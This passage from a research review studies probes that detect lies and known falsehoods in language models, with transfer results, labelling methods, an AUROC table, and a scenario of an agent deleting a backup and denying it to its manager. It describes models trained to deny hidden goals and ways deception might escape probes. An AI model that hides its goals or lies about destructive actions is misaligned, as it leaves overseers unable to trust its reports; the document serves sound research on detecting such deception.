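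*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found this pattern of poor transfer between pairs and strong results from joint training. It also used erasure to look for shared directions, and reports some common to all the kinds of truth tested, some common to a few, and some specific to one. Luikham's results are consistent with this. The directions for instructed and uninstructed deception had a cosine of about 0.5, far from identical but well above the 0.011 expected by chance. Nyoma's probe transferred perfectly from English lies to lies in four other languages, though all the lies were instructed.

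Poor training data seems to be the best-supported explanation overall for low transfer scores, and one form of this problem is a probe that learns to detect the instruction instead of the deception. Different kinds of lie probably involve partly different states, but low transfer scores alone are weak evidence for this because probes can learn many things other than deception.

### A narrower target

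Optimists reply that a probe needn't detect deception as such. *Telling FIBS* instead targets statements that the model makes but believes are false. It counts a model as believing a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for the claim, such as a tool's output, if the model reliably states the claim once researchers remove a pressure to deny it, or if the model did well on training data that it couldn't have fitted without taking the claim to be true.

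Labels in the first case are easy to produce because anyone can check them against the transcript. The researchers assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts this way and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Labels that depend on pressure are much less reliable. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review theirs, about a quarter changed.

Labeling lies in role-play requires a further rule. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a flat-earther. This rule makes the label clear, but it also counts statements that deceive nobody as lies.

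The hardest test uses replies whose wording doesn't reveal whether they are deceptive. In *Telling FIBS*, two specially trained models each denied having a particular hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, and with the reasoning removed, a probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers also report highly effective probes in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly. But the *Telling FIBS* probe was a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers, so the result may not extend to linear probes. The labels also assume that training gave each model a belief about its goal.

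Al Zami and colleagues ran a similar test with linear directions, using harm-pressure replies that were all the same denial, such as "I do not know the answer." To build a "knowledge direction," they added a scripted denial to 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could. They then took the mean difference between the two sets. For comparison, they built "persona directions" from the model playing honest and deceptive characters. The table gives each AUROC beside the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

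| Model | Knowledge direction | Best main persona direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

A score of 0.72 is unimpressive on Llama, where some random directions score as high. The persona directions mostly followed wording. One of them, built from characters who deny what they know, flagged 88% of Llama's lies in the full dataset and 95% of its honest denials.

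The knowledge direction did better than the random limit on three models, though only barely on Qwen, and the Gemma test had only 34 lies. Differences between the questions may partly explain the result, since the lies and honest denials answered different ones. Even so, these results show that researchers can test a probe for known falsehoods in a way they can't yet test one for deceptive intent.

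### From a known falsehood to a decision to deceive

A probe could detect every known falsehood without detecting a decision to deceive. For nearly all the models that *Telling FIBS* probed, other models or the researchers wrote the replies in the training data, so the probes learned to recognise falsehoods that those models hadn't chosen to state.

The knowledge direction is even less a measure of a decision. It reflects whether the model knows an answer, which doesn't depend on whether the model goes on to give the answer or deny it. The direction picks out lies only because every reply in the test is a denial, so the model is lying whenever it knows the answer.

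Under the working definition, the model trained to mislead Alice might decide to give a wrong answer if some internal state settles that it will. Deciding to deceive her also requires intent: the model must give that answer because of what she will then believe. Researchers could look for this by changing what the listener already knows. Suppose an agent has deleted a backup and must report to its manager, who has already seen the deletion log in half the runs. An agent conditioned to deny the deletion should do so in both halves, but an agent that lies tactically has much less reason to deny it to a manager who already knows. A probe for the decision to deceive should track this difference before the agent writes its report.

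Current probes provide little evidence about deception before the reply begins. In Luikham's uninstructed scenarios, a probe applied to the reply separated deceptive from honest cases with an AUROC of 0.981, but at the last token of the prompt the AUROC was 0.604. The model may not yet have decided to mislead anyone, or the probe may have failed to detect that decision.

Steering against the mean difference taken from that same token turned 86% of a small set of fabricated replies into honest ones, compared with 35% for random directions. However, Luikham added the vector at every token, so the result does not show when the model decided to fabricate. The tool-call experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues have the same limitation. A better test would change only the activation at the end of the prompt and check whether the agent still denies the deletion.

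That test could fail to detect deception even in a model that deceives people. Smith and colleagues compare such a model to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves that clear the way for another piece to attack. The program may find each one by searching through possible moves, without any internal signal that represents a discovered attack. If a model likewise produced each deception separately, its behaviour would show a pattern, but the deceptions would share no internal state for a probe to find.
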